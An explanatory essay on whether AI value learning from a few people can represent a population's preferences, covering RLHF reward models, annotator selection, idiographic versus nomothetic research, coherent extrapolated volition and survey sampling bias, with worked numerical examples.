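# Learning human values from a few people: can their preferences stand in for a population's?

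## What it means to learn values from a few people

Value learning means inferring what people want or consider right from their behaviour, choices or feedback, so that an AI system can act on it. Researchers turned to it because writing human values down directly seemed hopeless. Soares (2015) made the usual argument in *The Value Learning Problem* that a goal simple enough to specify leaves out most of what people care about, and that a powerful system pursuing it may push the omitted things to extremes. Engineers build a cat recogniser by training a program on labelled pictures rather than by defining a cat, and perhaps a system could learn what to value in a similar way. But labels come from particular people, often only a few, and the finished system may serve many others. When can the preferences of one person, or of a handful observed closely, stand in for a population's?

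Learning values is hard even with one person. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a person's values as a function that gives every outcome a number for how highly that person would rate it. The AI estimates this function from some of the person's behaviour. Many different values fit the same behaviour. For example, a man who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Most outcomes also never come up, so the AI has to extend its estimate to things the man has never shown any attitude towards.

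Some of the theory covers only one person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines value learning as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. Only the human knows what determines that reward, so the robot has to learn it from the human. Because the definition includes only one human, it does not cover a second person who wants something else.

Developers of language models have mostly worked with groups, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. First, developers take a model that can already predict text and train it further on good answers written by people. Next, they show annotators, the people whose ratings or comparisons train or test a model, two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. In one comparison, the prompt asked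 who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. From many comparisons, the developers fit a reward model, a learned function that scores an AI's outputs by how much it predicts people will prefer them. Finally, reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for changing too much from the starting model.

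The reward model usually rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses the same *r* for every annotator, and Liu and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming that all annotators share one preference mechanism. The model then cannot distinguish two annotators who firmly disagree from one who wavers. They add that before anyone fits a richer model, someone has to decide whether it should estimate an average, the preferences of a subgroup, those of each individual, or some compromise among them.

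### Who stands behind the data

Researchers' preferences also shape what a model learns from annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". These researchers wrote the labelling instructions and answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They also screened applicants, and counted it against anyone who agreed with the researchers' judgements less than 75% of the time. Under such a rule, the number of annotators overstates the number of independent points of view.

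Methods that start from written principles depend instead on the people who write them. Anthropic trains its Claude models with the help of a document describing the values and behaviour it intends for them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lists five people by name, along with several Claude models and many other contributors. OpenAI sought wider input for its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models. In August 2025 it reported that it had collected input from over 1,000 people worldwide and turned it into guidelines, which then went through internal review, so the reviewers also had a say.

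Soares wrote in 2015 that a superintelligent system under the control of a few operators would be an enormous moral hazard, and he asked whether anyone could build one that acted for all of humanity. A more ordinary version of the problem can arise without superintelligence or bad intent, when a developer sincerely wants to serve everybody but has data from only a few people.

### An example, and two kinds of "more data"

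Suppose an AI adviser has to decide how frank to be about a weak business plan or a poor manuscript. In this invented example, people rate what they want on a scale from 0 (comfort) to 100 (blunt truth), and the population mean is 50. People's long-run averages have a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people have averages between 35 and 65 if the distribution is bell-shaped. Each person's answers also vary between occasions, with a standard deviation of 20, so someone who asks for 70 on Monday may want 45 after a bad night.

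The between-person variance, 15² = 225, measures how much people's long-run averages differ. The within-person variance, 20² = 400, measures how much one person's responses differ from occasion to occasion.

A developer who wants more data can ask more people or ask the same people more often. Phan, Modersitzki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond nomothetics and idiographics*, treat the number of persons and the number of occasions as separate decisions in the design of a study. Write *N* for the number of people and *n* for the number of observations of each. If the developer picks people at random, and one answer does not influence the next, the typical error in estimating the population mean is

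√(225/*N* + 400/(*N* × *n*))

Asking the same people again shrinks only the second term. Here is what a budget of 100 answers buys:

| People (*N*) | Answers from each (*n*) | Typical error about the population mean | Typical error about one participant's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.5 | 20.0 |

A hundred answers from one woman describe her very well but the public poorly. Even a million answers from her would barely improve the estimate for the public, because its error cannot fall below 15. If a hundred people give one answer each instead, the developer learns the public mean quite well but almost nothing about any one participant.

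Reporting only the total number of comparisons in a dataset hides this choice. How evenly the answers are spread across people also matters. The Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences uses the example of an AI assistant that learns from past reviews for a scientific conference. If every review counts equally, reviewers who write more of them get more weight, and these tend to be senior people at well-known institutions. In the truth-or-comfort example, if one enthusiast with an average of 80 supplies half the answers and people averaging 50 supply the rest, the pooled mean is 65.

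The example unrealistically treats variation between occasions as pure noise, which averages out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that annotators' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that shift may reflect real differences of opinion between consistent and inconsistent annotators. But if people make up answers on the spot and the question's wording pushes them all the same way, increasing *N* or *n* will not remove the error.

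### Three directions of inference

Take someone in the example, Ruth, and suppose that her long-run average is exactly 65.

If we conclude from Ruth's 65 that people in general want 65, we are inferring from a person to a population. That conclusion is off by 15 points, the typical error for one person picked at random. RLHF developers make the same kind of inference from a group when they fit a reward model to their annotators' preferences and apply it to all their users.

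Inferring from a population to a person means taking the survey mean of 50 and treating Ruth as a 50. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Spotify, which predicts whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band from population data and the listener's own history. He doubts that the method extends very far, because many human situations are too personal to have useful precedents in the population. Phan and colleagues call the general difficulty the population-to-individual problem. In extreme cases, a statement about the average person is true of nobody. If half the public scored 35 and the other half 65, the mean would still be 50 and the standard deviation still 15, but an adviser tuned to 50 would suit no one. Statistics across people match the statistics of one person over time only under a strict condition called ergodicity.

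Inferring from one person to another means expecting Ruth's neighbour Tom to want 65 because she does. On the figures above, this is a poor guess. The difference between the averages of two people picked at random has a standard deviation of about 21 (15 × √2), so someone who knew only the population mean would usually predict what Tom wants better than someone who knew only Ruth's preferences, even perfectly.

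Yet people constantly reason from one person's values to another's, and they are often right. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is quite sure that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He explains that particular values can be worked out from basic ones. A scorpion threatens health and bodily integrity, which nearly everyone cares about. The inference is safe because people hardly differ on this preference. In the example's terms, its between-person variance is close to zero, compared with 225 for bluntness. Much of the disagreement about learning from a few people concerns how many human values are nearly universal, like the aversion to scorpions, and how many vary widely, like views on bluntness.

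All of these inferences depend on knowing Ruth's 65, which nobody observes directly. Researchers would have to estimate it from a sample of occasions in her life, and after four answers their typical error would still be 10 points.

### Idiographic and nomothetic

Psychologists have argued about the individual and the general for more than a century, mostly using two terms that the German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband introduced in an 1894 speech. *The Person as a Focus for Research* (Lundh, 2015) recounts his reasoning. Windelband disliked the division of knowledge into natural sciences and humanities, partly because psychology shared its subject with the humanities and its methods with the natural sciences. He proposed sorting disciplines by the kind of knowledge they seek. Nomothetic sciences seek general laws, and idiographic sciences seek an account of particular, unrepeatable events.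 Biology could be either, nomothetic when it describes enduring types of organism and idiographic when it tells the history of evolution. He classed psychology as nomothetic. In 1911 the psychologist William Stern objected that the terms described two ways of studying a subject rather than two groups of disciplines, and that researchers often had to move between them within a single investigation.

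Most psychologists now use "nomothetic" and "idiographic" to contrast the study of many people with the study of one, a usage that owes most to Gordon Allport. According to *A war of words* (Robinson, 2012), Allport picked up the terms in Hugo Münsterberg's seminars at Harvard, where Münsterberg criticised them. In his 1937 textbook on personality, Allport used "nomothetic" for measuring many people on common traits and "idiographic" for studying how personality is organised within one individual. He hoped the two approaches would coexist, but psychologists took sides, and by 1961 he had given up both words.

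Robinson thinks the term "nomothetic" lost a useful meaning between Windelband and Allport. Windelband had described laws as *allgemein*, common to all. Early experimenters in the tradition of Wilhelm Wundt looked for such laws by studying people one at a time, and proposed a general law when the same pattern turned up in every case. Allport's "nomothetic" covered only research in the tradition of Francis Galton, which gathered many people and analysed the group's means and correlations. A group mean does not establish what is common to all, but a close study of a few individuals can aim at a general law. If researchers followed twelve people for months and each of them wanted more comfort after a bad night, that would be a Wundtian finding, whereas a survey mean of 50 is a Galtonian one.

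Phan and colleagues argue that current use of the two words conflates at least two separate choices. The first is whether to study persons or populations. The second is whether to generalise not at all, only about the person or population studied, or to others as well. Together these give six combinations, and the paper lists 25 further criteria. Their example is the sentence "People have the need to believe in a just world", which could be a claim about everyone, everyone in some group, most people, some people, or an average person who may not exist. "People want the truth from an adviser" has the same five readings, and a system trained on one of them could behave badly under another.

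Kuper, Andresen and colleagues (2025), in *From persons to general principles*, instead divide the matter into 16 decisions about the research question, the design, and the analysis and interpretation. They treat a study's fitness for idiographic or nomothetic conclusions as a matter of degree. A dataset with many people and many observations of each can support both. The data need to fit the question, and Lundh (2023) offers a workable test in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, which is that questions of the form "how common is…?" need a sample of the population. He finds that the most common mismatch in psychology is using population data to answer questions about persons. AI developers also risk the opposite mistake when they consult a few dozen annotators to learn what the public wants.

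### Four views

Some people think a few people are enough, because humans share most of their important values and close study of a handful will reveal them. Others think a sample of the population is necessary, because studying a few people, however closely, can't show how the rest differ from them. A third group would study each person separately, arguing that an average may describe nobody and that an AI should learn the values of the individual it serves from that individual. Others would pool single-person studies, so that what they learn about each person also improves their estimates for everyone else. Medical researchers do this with n-of-1 trials, in which one patient tries the competing treatments in turn.

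## The view that a few people are enough

People who hold this view often start from the claim that any two humans look nearly identical compared with the minds an engineer could build. They conclude that the hard part is learning from even one human, and that it matters much less which one. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) wrote in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that human psychology has hundreds of drives. If humans are as alike as this view supposes, almost anyone's brain contains all of them.

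### Why complex machinery has to be shared

The evidence for this likeness comes mainly from evolutionary theory. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) asked how a species can have a common nature when each member is genetically unique. They answered that complex adaptations, such as an eye or an emotion, depend on many genes working together, and sexual reproduction shuffles those genes in every generation. If the necessary genes varied much from person to person, hardly anyone would inherit a complete set.

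Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, gave a numerical example. Suppose an adaptation has six interdependent parts, each requiring a gene that 10% of the population carries. If people inherit the genes independently, the chance that someone has all six is

0.1⁶ = 0.000001

or one in a million. Even that lucky person would rarely pass the adaptation on. If a child takes each gene at random from one parent or the other, a child of this person and an average partner has a 55% chance of getting each gene and about a 3% chance of getting all six. Natural selection can hardly favour a machine that falls apart in the next generation. If 99% of people carry each gene, on the other hand, 94% of them have the whole adaptation.

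So such machinery has to evolve one gene at a time. The first gene spreads because it is useful by itself. Once nearly everyone has it, a second gene that depends on it becomes useful and spreads too, and so on. By the time an adaptation has dozens of parts, every healthy member of the species has some version of it. One bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Yudkowsky allowed one exception, for differences between the sexes.

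He applied the same reasoning to the brain. He pointed out that anthropologists who meet an unfamiliar people hardly bother to report that its members joke, tell stories, make promises and get jealous. If the brain mechanisms that produce values are equally uniform across people, a researcher could learn how they work by studying a few people, much as an anatomist can learn roughly how everyone's heart works by dissecting a few.

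### Where the evolutionary argument stops

People can have the same psychological machinery and still have different priorities, and Tooby and Cosmides did not claim otherwise. They distinguished people's innate psychology, which they think is universal, from their manifest psychology, the traits and behaviour that result when the innate mechanisms operate in particular circumstances. In one of their examples, female ants all start with the same developmental program, and diet determines whether each becomes a worker or a queen. Humans might similarly share a mechanism that sets how much they want blunt advice according to how criticism went for them in childhood. Ruth could then want 65 on the scale from comfort to truth while her neighbour Tom wanted 40, even though their innate psychology was the same. A developer who understood the mechanism could predict Tom's preference, but only after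 learning about his childhood.

Tooby and Cosmides also accept that genes make people differ, but they argue that the differences are mostly quantitative variation in the parts of a universal design. Priorities are also a matter of degree, so two people who share the same values and give them almost the same weights can still want opposite things from an adviser. Suppose both value honesty and comfort, and a blunt review of a manuscript scores 10 for honesty and 2 for comfort, while a gentle one scores 3 and 9. The person who gives honesty 55% of the weight prefers the blunt review, by 6.4 to 5.7, and the person who gives it 45% prefers the gentle one, by 6.3 to 5.6.

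Studies of twins point the same way. Behaviour geneticists have found that many values and attitudes are partly heritable, which means that genetic differences account for part of the variation among people:

heritability = genetic variance / total variance

A heritable value is one on which people differ. If everyone had the same values, there would be no variance to explain. Genes build the human heart, but having a heart isn't heritable in this sense, because everybody has one. Tooby and Cosmides can accept the finding, since they attribute most heritable psychological differences to genetic noise or to side effects of other adaptations, such as the biochemical variety that protects a population against parasites. But the origin of a difference hardly matters for an AI that is learning values, because a preference that began as genetic noise is still that person's preference.

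Natural selection can also keep people different. Yudkowsky considered whether a single gene might switch a person between two complex designs, and he asked why the better design would not simply replace the other. A commenter under his essay answered that some traits are an advantage only while they are rare, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. The textbook example is a contest over food between aggressive "hawks" and peaceful "doves". Suppose the food is worth 4 points and losing a fight takes away 10. Two hawks fight and average −3 each, two doves share and get 2 each, and a hawk that meets a dove takes all 4. When 40% are hawks, both types average 1.2 points. Hawks do worse than doves above that share and better below it, so neither type dies out.

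This does not refute the universal design, because a population of identical people who each fought 40% of the time would produce the same balance. Tooby and Cosmides favour explanations of that kind, in which everyone has the same set of strategies and circumstances determine which one a person uses. The theory alone can't establish which kind of population humans are. But if humans are a mixture of types, an AI that studied one person closely would be badly wrong about the population's values.

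Small genetic changes can also spread much faster than complex ones. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (Kaj Sotala, 2010) summarises a contested book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. They agree that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations in the last 50,000 years, but emphasise how much minor adaptations can do in that time. A Russian scientist needed only about forty years of selective breeding to turn wild foxes into friendly animals that enjoyed human company. That is far too short a time for new brain machinery to evolve, so breeding presumably changed the strength of existing fears and attractions. Breeders select far more harshly than nature does, but the foxes show that an animal's priorities can change a lot while its basic design stays the same.

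The argument also covers only what people inherit biologically. When a commenter asked whether it applied to ideas, Yudkowsky replied that it did not, because people can change many parts of an idea at once. People acquire their religious and political commitments, which divide them deeply, largely through culture. Another commenter remarked that humans may be virtually alike compared with all possible minds and still vary enormously from a human point of view. Evolutionary theory gives good reason to expect that others share one person's aversion to scorpions in the bedroom, but much less reason to expect that they share that person's taste for blunt advice.

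### Agreement after reflection

Another argument for relying on a few people is that, although people want different things today, much of the difference would disappear if they thought for long enough. This argument developed around Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligent AI should act on people's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had developed further together.

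In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a plain sense, Fred wants box B. A short extrapolation shows what he would ask for if he knew the facts, and he would readily accept the result if somebody explained it. Longer extrapolations might reach conclusions that he would accept only after years of education, or that his present self could not understand.

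"Coherent" means that the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so he did not intend a simple majority vote. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives two examples. Nearly everyone might want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, while no amount of reflection would bring them to agree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their toppings.

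Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect agreement. Some disputes rest on factual mistakes, and better information would end them. Others come from poor reasoning, or from impulses that people would disown if they were more like the people they wished to be. He also thought that hatreds cancel out across people, as when Indians hate Pakistan and Pakistanis hate India, while goodwill towards everyone adds up.

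The last of these reasons counts against learning from one person, because hatreds cancel only if the AI learns from both sides. An AI that extrapolated a single Indian nationalist would have nothing to offset his hostility to Pakistan, and could remove it only through reflection. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that reflection might produce no agreement at all, in which case he wanted the AI to stop rather than force an answer. According to Arbital, it is unlikely that every human embodies the same underlying moral questions.

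### The one-brain prediction

One supporter of CEV has nevertheless predicted, in an online discussion, that extrapolating his or her own brain would give the same ultimate answers as extrapolating everybody's. The supporter gave two reasons. The first was that, on reflection, he or she would probably choose to take everyone else's wishes into account, and could instruct the AI to do so. The second was that the universe holds so many resources that one person's selfish desires would soon be satisfied, leaving nearly everything for the welfare of others.

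Even if the first reason is right, it shows only that a considerate person would want the AI to find out what other people prefer. If Ruth wants Tom to have the kind of advice he prefers, an AI that knows only Ruth learns that it should respect Tom's preference but doesn't learn what that preference is. Studying one generous person closely could therefore teach an AI to consult other people, but the developer would still need data from those people.

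A commenter on Arbital's account agreed that a vastly richer world could satisfy everyone who just wants a happy, normal life. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those wishes conflict however rich the world becomes, as when one person wants a planet left wild and another wants cities on it.

The answer also depends heavily on whose brain is used. Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20% of people care about kindness and fairness in a way that would survive extrapolation. If so, a brain picked at random would give the unkind answer four times out of five. A brain picked from the kind 20% would give a better answer, at least by that group's standards, but it would not represent humanity as a whole.

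### A chosen few

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, compares four ways to carry out CEV: extrapolate everyone together, extrapolate each person separately, or extrapolate either one person or a selected group on behalf of everyone. It argues against using one person because that person might be a psychopath, a risk that shrinks as the group grows. It recommends a selected group as a compromise and suggests the living Nobel Prize winners, excluding Peace Prize winners to keep the choice politically neutral.

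The case for using only a few people is partly practical. Scanning more than seven billion brains might be too expensive, and some people would refuse. A small group with similar ideas would also have fewer conflicting goals, so it would be easier to design a process that produced any answer. The post treats every extra difficulty as a danger because delay gives careless developers more time to build a dangerous AI.

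But similar people are not good representatives just because it is easy to find agreement among them. They may agree because they share an upbringing or a profession, in which case their agreement is no evidence of what people from other backgrounds prefer. Adding more of them would not help. In the truth-or-comfort example, if prize-winning scientists averaged 70 against a population mean of 50, a thousand of them would still miss the public's preference by 20 points. According to the post, scientists probably have better values than average. A commenter replied that laureates stand out mainly for their intelligence, and that CEV is already based on what people would want if they were more intelligent. The post also acknowledges that a small group might fall under the influence of one person or ideology.

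### Why CEV includes everyone

Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate the values of every living human. He thought AI programmers were ordinary people who deserved no larger vote than anyone else, and in *What I Think, If Not Why* he repeated that they should not impose their personal values on the AI. To test his own judgement, he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would want them to look beyond their present beliefs and include the whole world, and he thought he should do the same. The LessWrong post rejects the idea that both should follow the same advice. Its author would rather al-Qaeda used all of humanity, but feels able to judge that using Nobel laureates would be better still.

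Yudkowsky had a more technical reply to people who wanted to start from the wisest. He argued that an AI has to get its definition of wisdom from someone, and that programmers who supplied their own would be indirectly choosing the rulers. The wisest people alive might also not be wise enough, in which case the AI would have to extrapolate what they would want if they were wiser. He asked why an AI that could do this for them shouldn't do it for everyone.

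He also hoped to remove a motive for fighting over the AI. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program in a favourite number, but both could accept an AI that worked out the answer from the evidence. People who disagree about values might likewise all accept a process that gives everyone's extrapolated wishes equal weight, provided they accept it before anyone knows the result. The process described on Arbital counts the wishes of young children and of tribes who have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals and the dead at the start, because the living could include them later if they would want that on reflection.

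Most of these reasons concern who is entitled to decide, so they would hold even if one brain did give the right answer. But Yudkowsky also made a statistical point, that an AI might predict a whole population's extrapolated wishes more reliably than any individual's, just as a pollster can be surer of a vote share than of one person's vote. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something on reflection, without being sure about any one of them.

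He rejected separate individual volitions as a starting point for a different reason. If the AI began by giving each person their own wish, the programmers would have to decide in advance what counts as an individual and what happens when one person's wish affects another. No individual could later change those rules for everyone, so the programmers' mistakes would be permanent. A collective process could decide to hand control to individuals, but individuals acting separately could not return it to a collective process. In one of his examples, an AI that extrapolated only what a six-month-old wants might never lead the child towards becoming an ordinary adult, because the parents have that aim and the infant does not.

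He did have a fallback close to the few-people view. If extrapolating everybody gave an unacceptable result, the programmers might turn to "an idealized generic human", perhaps with an added push towards altruism. He would allow them about three attempts in all, because programmers who tried many alternatives would choose the one that suited themselves.

### Treating each person as a full experiment

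Experimental psychologists have a more practical reason for trusting small samples. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus measured forgetting by testing only himself on long series of nonsense syllables he had memorised. He forgot quickly at first and then more slowly, and later researchers found the same pattern in other people. Psychophysicists, who study how sensations depend on physical stimuli, still often test a handful of observers over thousands of trials each.

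Philip Smith and Daniel Little defended studying only a few participants in *Small Is Beautiful* (2018). In what they call a small-N design, each participant is a complete experiment, and the next participant is a replication. They simulated a study of response times and found that analysing participants one by one detected effects more reliably than analysing the group average. The average could also obscure what individuals were doing. They argued that adding participants does not make up for weak measurement or weak theory.

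Neuropsychologists have even drawn conclusions from one patient. Alfonso Caramazza argued in the 1980s that researchers should not average brain-damaged patients together, because two patients with the same diagnosis may have lost different abilities. To infer from a single patient how healthy minds work, he had to assume that everybody's cognitive system had the same basic structure before the damage. This universality assumption plays much the same role in his argument as psychological unity does in Yudkowsky's.

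A small-N study cannot establish that assumption by itself. Take the twelve people who all wanted more comfort after a bad night, and suppose that researchers had picked them at random. If 22% of the population were exceptions, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none among the twelve:

(1 − 0.22)¹² ≈ 0.05

At the usual 95% confidence limit, exceptions could therefore make up as much as 22% of the population, or 63% with three participants. Psychophysicists can be more confident than these limits alone would justify because they have independent grounds for thinking that healthy eyes and ears work alike, but researchers who study values have weaker grounds for assuming that people are similar.

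Small-N researchers also tend to look for the form of a relationship, which can be the same across people even when the numbers in it differ. Two people's forgetting curves may have the same shape, though one person forgets faster. All twelve participants might move 15 points towards comfort after a bad night, starting from anywhere between 30 and 80. A developer could then build the 15-point shift into an adviser for everybody, but would still have to find out where each user starts.

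### Mistaking one's own mind for everyone's

People's confidence that others are like them is poor evidence that others are. Scott Alexander's *Generalizing From One Example* (2009) recounts a debate from the late 1800s over whether people really see pictures in their minds or only talk as if they do. According to his account, quoted by Econlib (2012), Francis Galton settled the debate with detailed surveys, which found that about 3% of people could form no mental images at all, about 5% had perfect imagery, and the rest were in between. People with and without imagery had each assumed that everyone else was like them, and some supposed that anyone who said otherwise was lying or had misunderstood the question. Alexander's former professor David Berman called this mistake the typical mind fallacy.

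Everyone in that debate had observed their own mind for a lifetime but had no way to tell which of its features were common, and more observation would not have helped. A small study could have led to the same mistake. If 3% of people have no imagery, a random group of twelve includes none of them 69% of the time. Such differences can stay hidden for a long time. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay mentioned face blindness, which might affect 2% of people and had gone largely unnoticed because those who have it learn to compensate and seldom talk about it.

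LessWrong's entry on the *typical mind fallacy* also describes the opposite mistake, an atypical mind fallacy, in which people believe that nobody else thinks as they do. Because introspection can mislead people in either direction, developers who rely on it to decide which values are universal need some outside check, as do annotators asked what most people would prefer.

### What convergence would look like

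Evidence that people's values converge when they reflect would considerably strengthen the case for learning from a few people. Researchers would need to test whether this happens when people reflect separately, because people who agree more after a discussion may be giving way to the most confident speaker or to the majority.

Researchers could test for convergence by dividing several hundred people at random into groups of ten, giving every group the same facts and several weeks to discuss them, and keeping the groups apart. If each group simply settled on the average of its members' starting views, its members would all agree, but the groups' final answers on the truth-or-comfort scale would still have a standard deviation of about 4.7 (the example's 15 divided by √10). Convergence would mean a standard deviation clearly below 4.7, while a higher one would suggest that the discussions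 had moved groups in different directions.

Individuals would need a similar test. If Ruth's conclusion depends on whether she hears the case for kindness or the case for candour first, her reflection has no single result to generalise from. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that different possible futures of the same Fred, each after years of education, would probably design different AIs. Arbital raises a related problem about a person whose pizza preferences are circular. If what this person would ask for varies widely with how somebody explains the inconsistency, Arbital suggests falling back on simpler ways of helping, such as letting the person choose.

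Many societies that once accepted slavery came to condemn it, which is some evidence that people's values converge as they reflect. But those societies traded with, conquered and read one another, so they didn't reach that view independently. The most direct test would be to ask a few people to reflect at length, then use their conclusions to predict what strangers would conclude after reflecting independently. If reflection cut the standard deviation between people from 15 points to 3, one person's considered view would typically differ from the population's average by only about 3 points. If it stayed at 15, one person's view would represent the population no better after reflection than before.

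## The view that only a sample of the population will do

A developer who doesn't know how alike people are needs a way of choosing participants that works however much people differ. Survey researchers choose participants at random, so that everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. They care more about random selection than about the number of answers, because it breaks any link between what people think and whether they end up in the data.

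Suppose a developer asks 100 randomly chosen people, once each, how blunt they want an adviser to be. On the figures used earlier, with a population mean of 50, their average will typically be off by 2.5 points. Another developer uses the first 100 users who reply to a pop-up question. Outspoken people answer pop-ups more readily, and the people who reply have a true average of 62, so this sample's average will be about 12 points too high. If both developers increase their samples to 10,000 people, the random sample's typical error falls to 0.25 points. The pop-up average is still about 12 points too high, but its reported margin of error is now only half a point.

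### When 250,000 answers are worth ten

Researchers can rarely measure an error of this kind because they seldom know the true figure, but for COVID-19 vaccination they had an official count. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count of US adults who had received a first dose. The largest survey recruited people through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By mid-May 2021 it overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high. A panel run by Axios and the polling company Ipsos had only about 1,000 responses per wave but was 4.2 points too high, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Ipsos recruited its panel by post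 from a random sample of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members without a home connection.

The paper splits the error of any survey average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((*M* − *N*)/*N*) × σ

Here *N* people answer out of a population of *M*, σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey records it. If half of the roughly 255 million adults in the United States are vaccinated and 250,000 respond, a ρ of 0.01 produces an error of 16 percentage points, about the typical error of a random sample of ten people. Random selection keeps ρ down to around 1/√*M*, or 0.00006 in this example.

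Weighting the answers afterwards does not fully solve the problem. The Facebook survey had far too few people without a college degree and was not weighted by education, which explains part of its error. But the Household Pulse was weighted by education and race, and it was still 14 points off. Weighting can make a sample match the public on every characteristic the researchers recorded, but people who answer surveys may still differ from people of the same age, race and education who don't.

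Careful design doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared two surveys in India with official vaccination records. A large online survey with about 25,000 responses a week was only as accurate as a random sample of 2 people, and a smaller designed survey of about 2,700 was only as accurate as a random sample of 9. Bias also makes the usual confidence intervals more misleading as samples grow. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), on the 2024 US presidential election, calculates that if polls reach the same fraction of voters and have the same correlation (ρ) between responding and vote choice, a sample four times as large will give an estimate twice as many standard errors from the truth.

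AI developers have mostly used convenient samples. *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and the contracting firms Upwork and Scale AI among the usual sources of annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes OpenAI's practice of screening applicants for agreement with its researchers, which is close to the opposite of random selection. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges developers to make the annotator pool reflect the diversity of the people a system will serve. The vaccine surveys suggest that matching demographic quotas would improve the samples but would not substitute for random selection.

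### Fitting one reward model amounts to holding a vote

Even with a perfect sample, developers must decide what to do when its members disagree. Those who fit a single reward model usually make this decision without noticing.

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts people's choices between two answers from the answers' scores, without accounting for who is choosing. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences people's choices but is missing from the reward model's inputs, such as the annotator's identity or income, the instructions they received, or the day of the week. They proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the others.

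Suppose developers have unlimited comparisons, every pair of answers comes up equally often, and the model can give any answer any score. Fitting then adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the order of the scores matches the order of the actual win rates. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

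To see what this can do, suppose an AI adviser may review a weak manuscript bluntly or gently. Sixty per cent of people slightly prefer the blunt review, and the other 40% strongly prefer the gentle one. A majority vote picks the blunt review. So does the Borda count, because with only two answers it is the same as a majority vote. Now add a third option, empty flattery. Everyone likes it less than the gentle review, but the minority would rather have flattery than bluntness. The ratings here are out of 10:

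| Review | Rating by the 60% | Rating by the 40% | Average rating | Average win rate (Borda) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 6 | 1 | 4.0 | 60% |
| Gentle | 5 | 9 | 6.6 | 70% |
| Flattering | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 20% |

The blunt review still wins a majority vote against either alternative, but the reward model now ranks the gentle review first. Fitting the formula to these comparisons gives the gentle review a lead of about 0.3 points over the blunt one, which implies that 58% of people prefer it, when in fact 40% do.

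In this case the reward model agrees with the average ratings only by luck, because the result depends on which other answers are in the comparison. If the third option had been a savage review that everyone liked less than the blunt one, the blunt review would have stayed ahead. This dependence is a particular worry with language models, which can produce many paraphrases of the same answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that adding near-duplicates can change the scores of unrelated answers.

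People can also manipulate the result by misreporting their preferences. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer flattery to the gentle review, the gentle review's average win rate would drop to 40% and the blunt one would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators in general have an incentive to do this.

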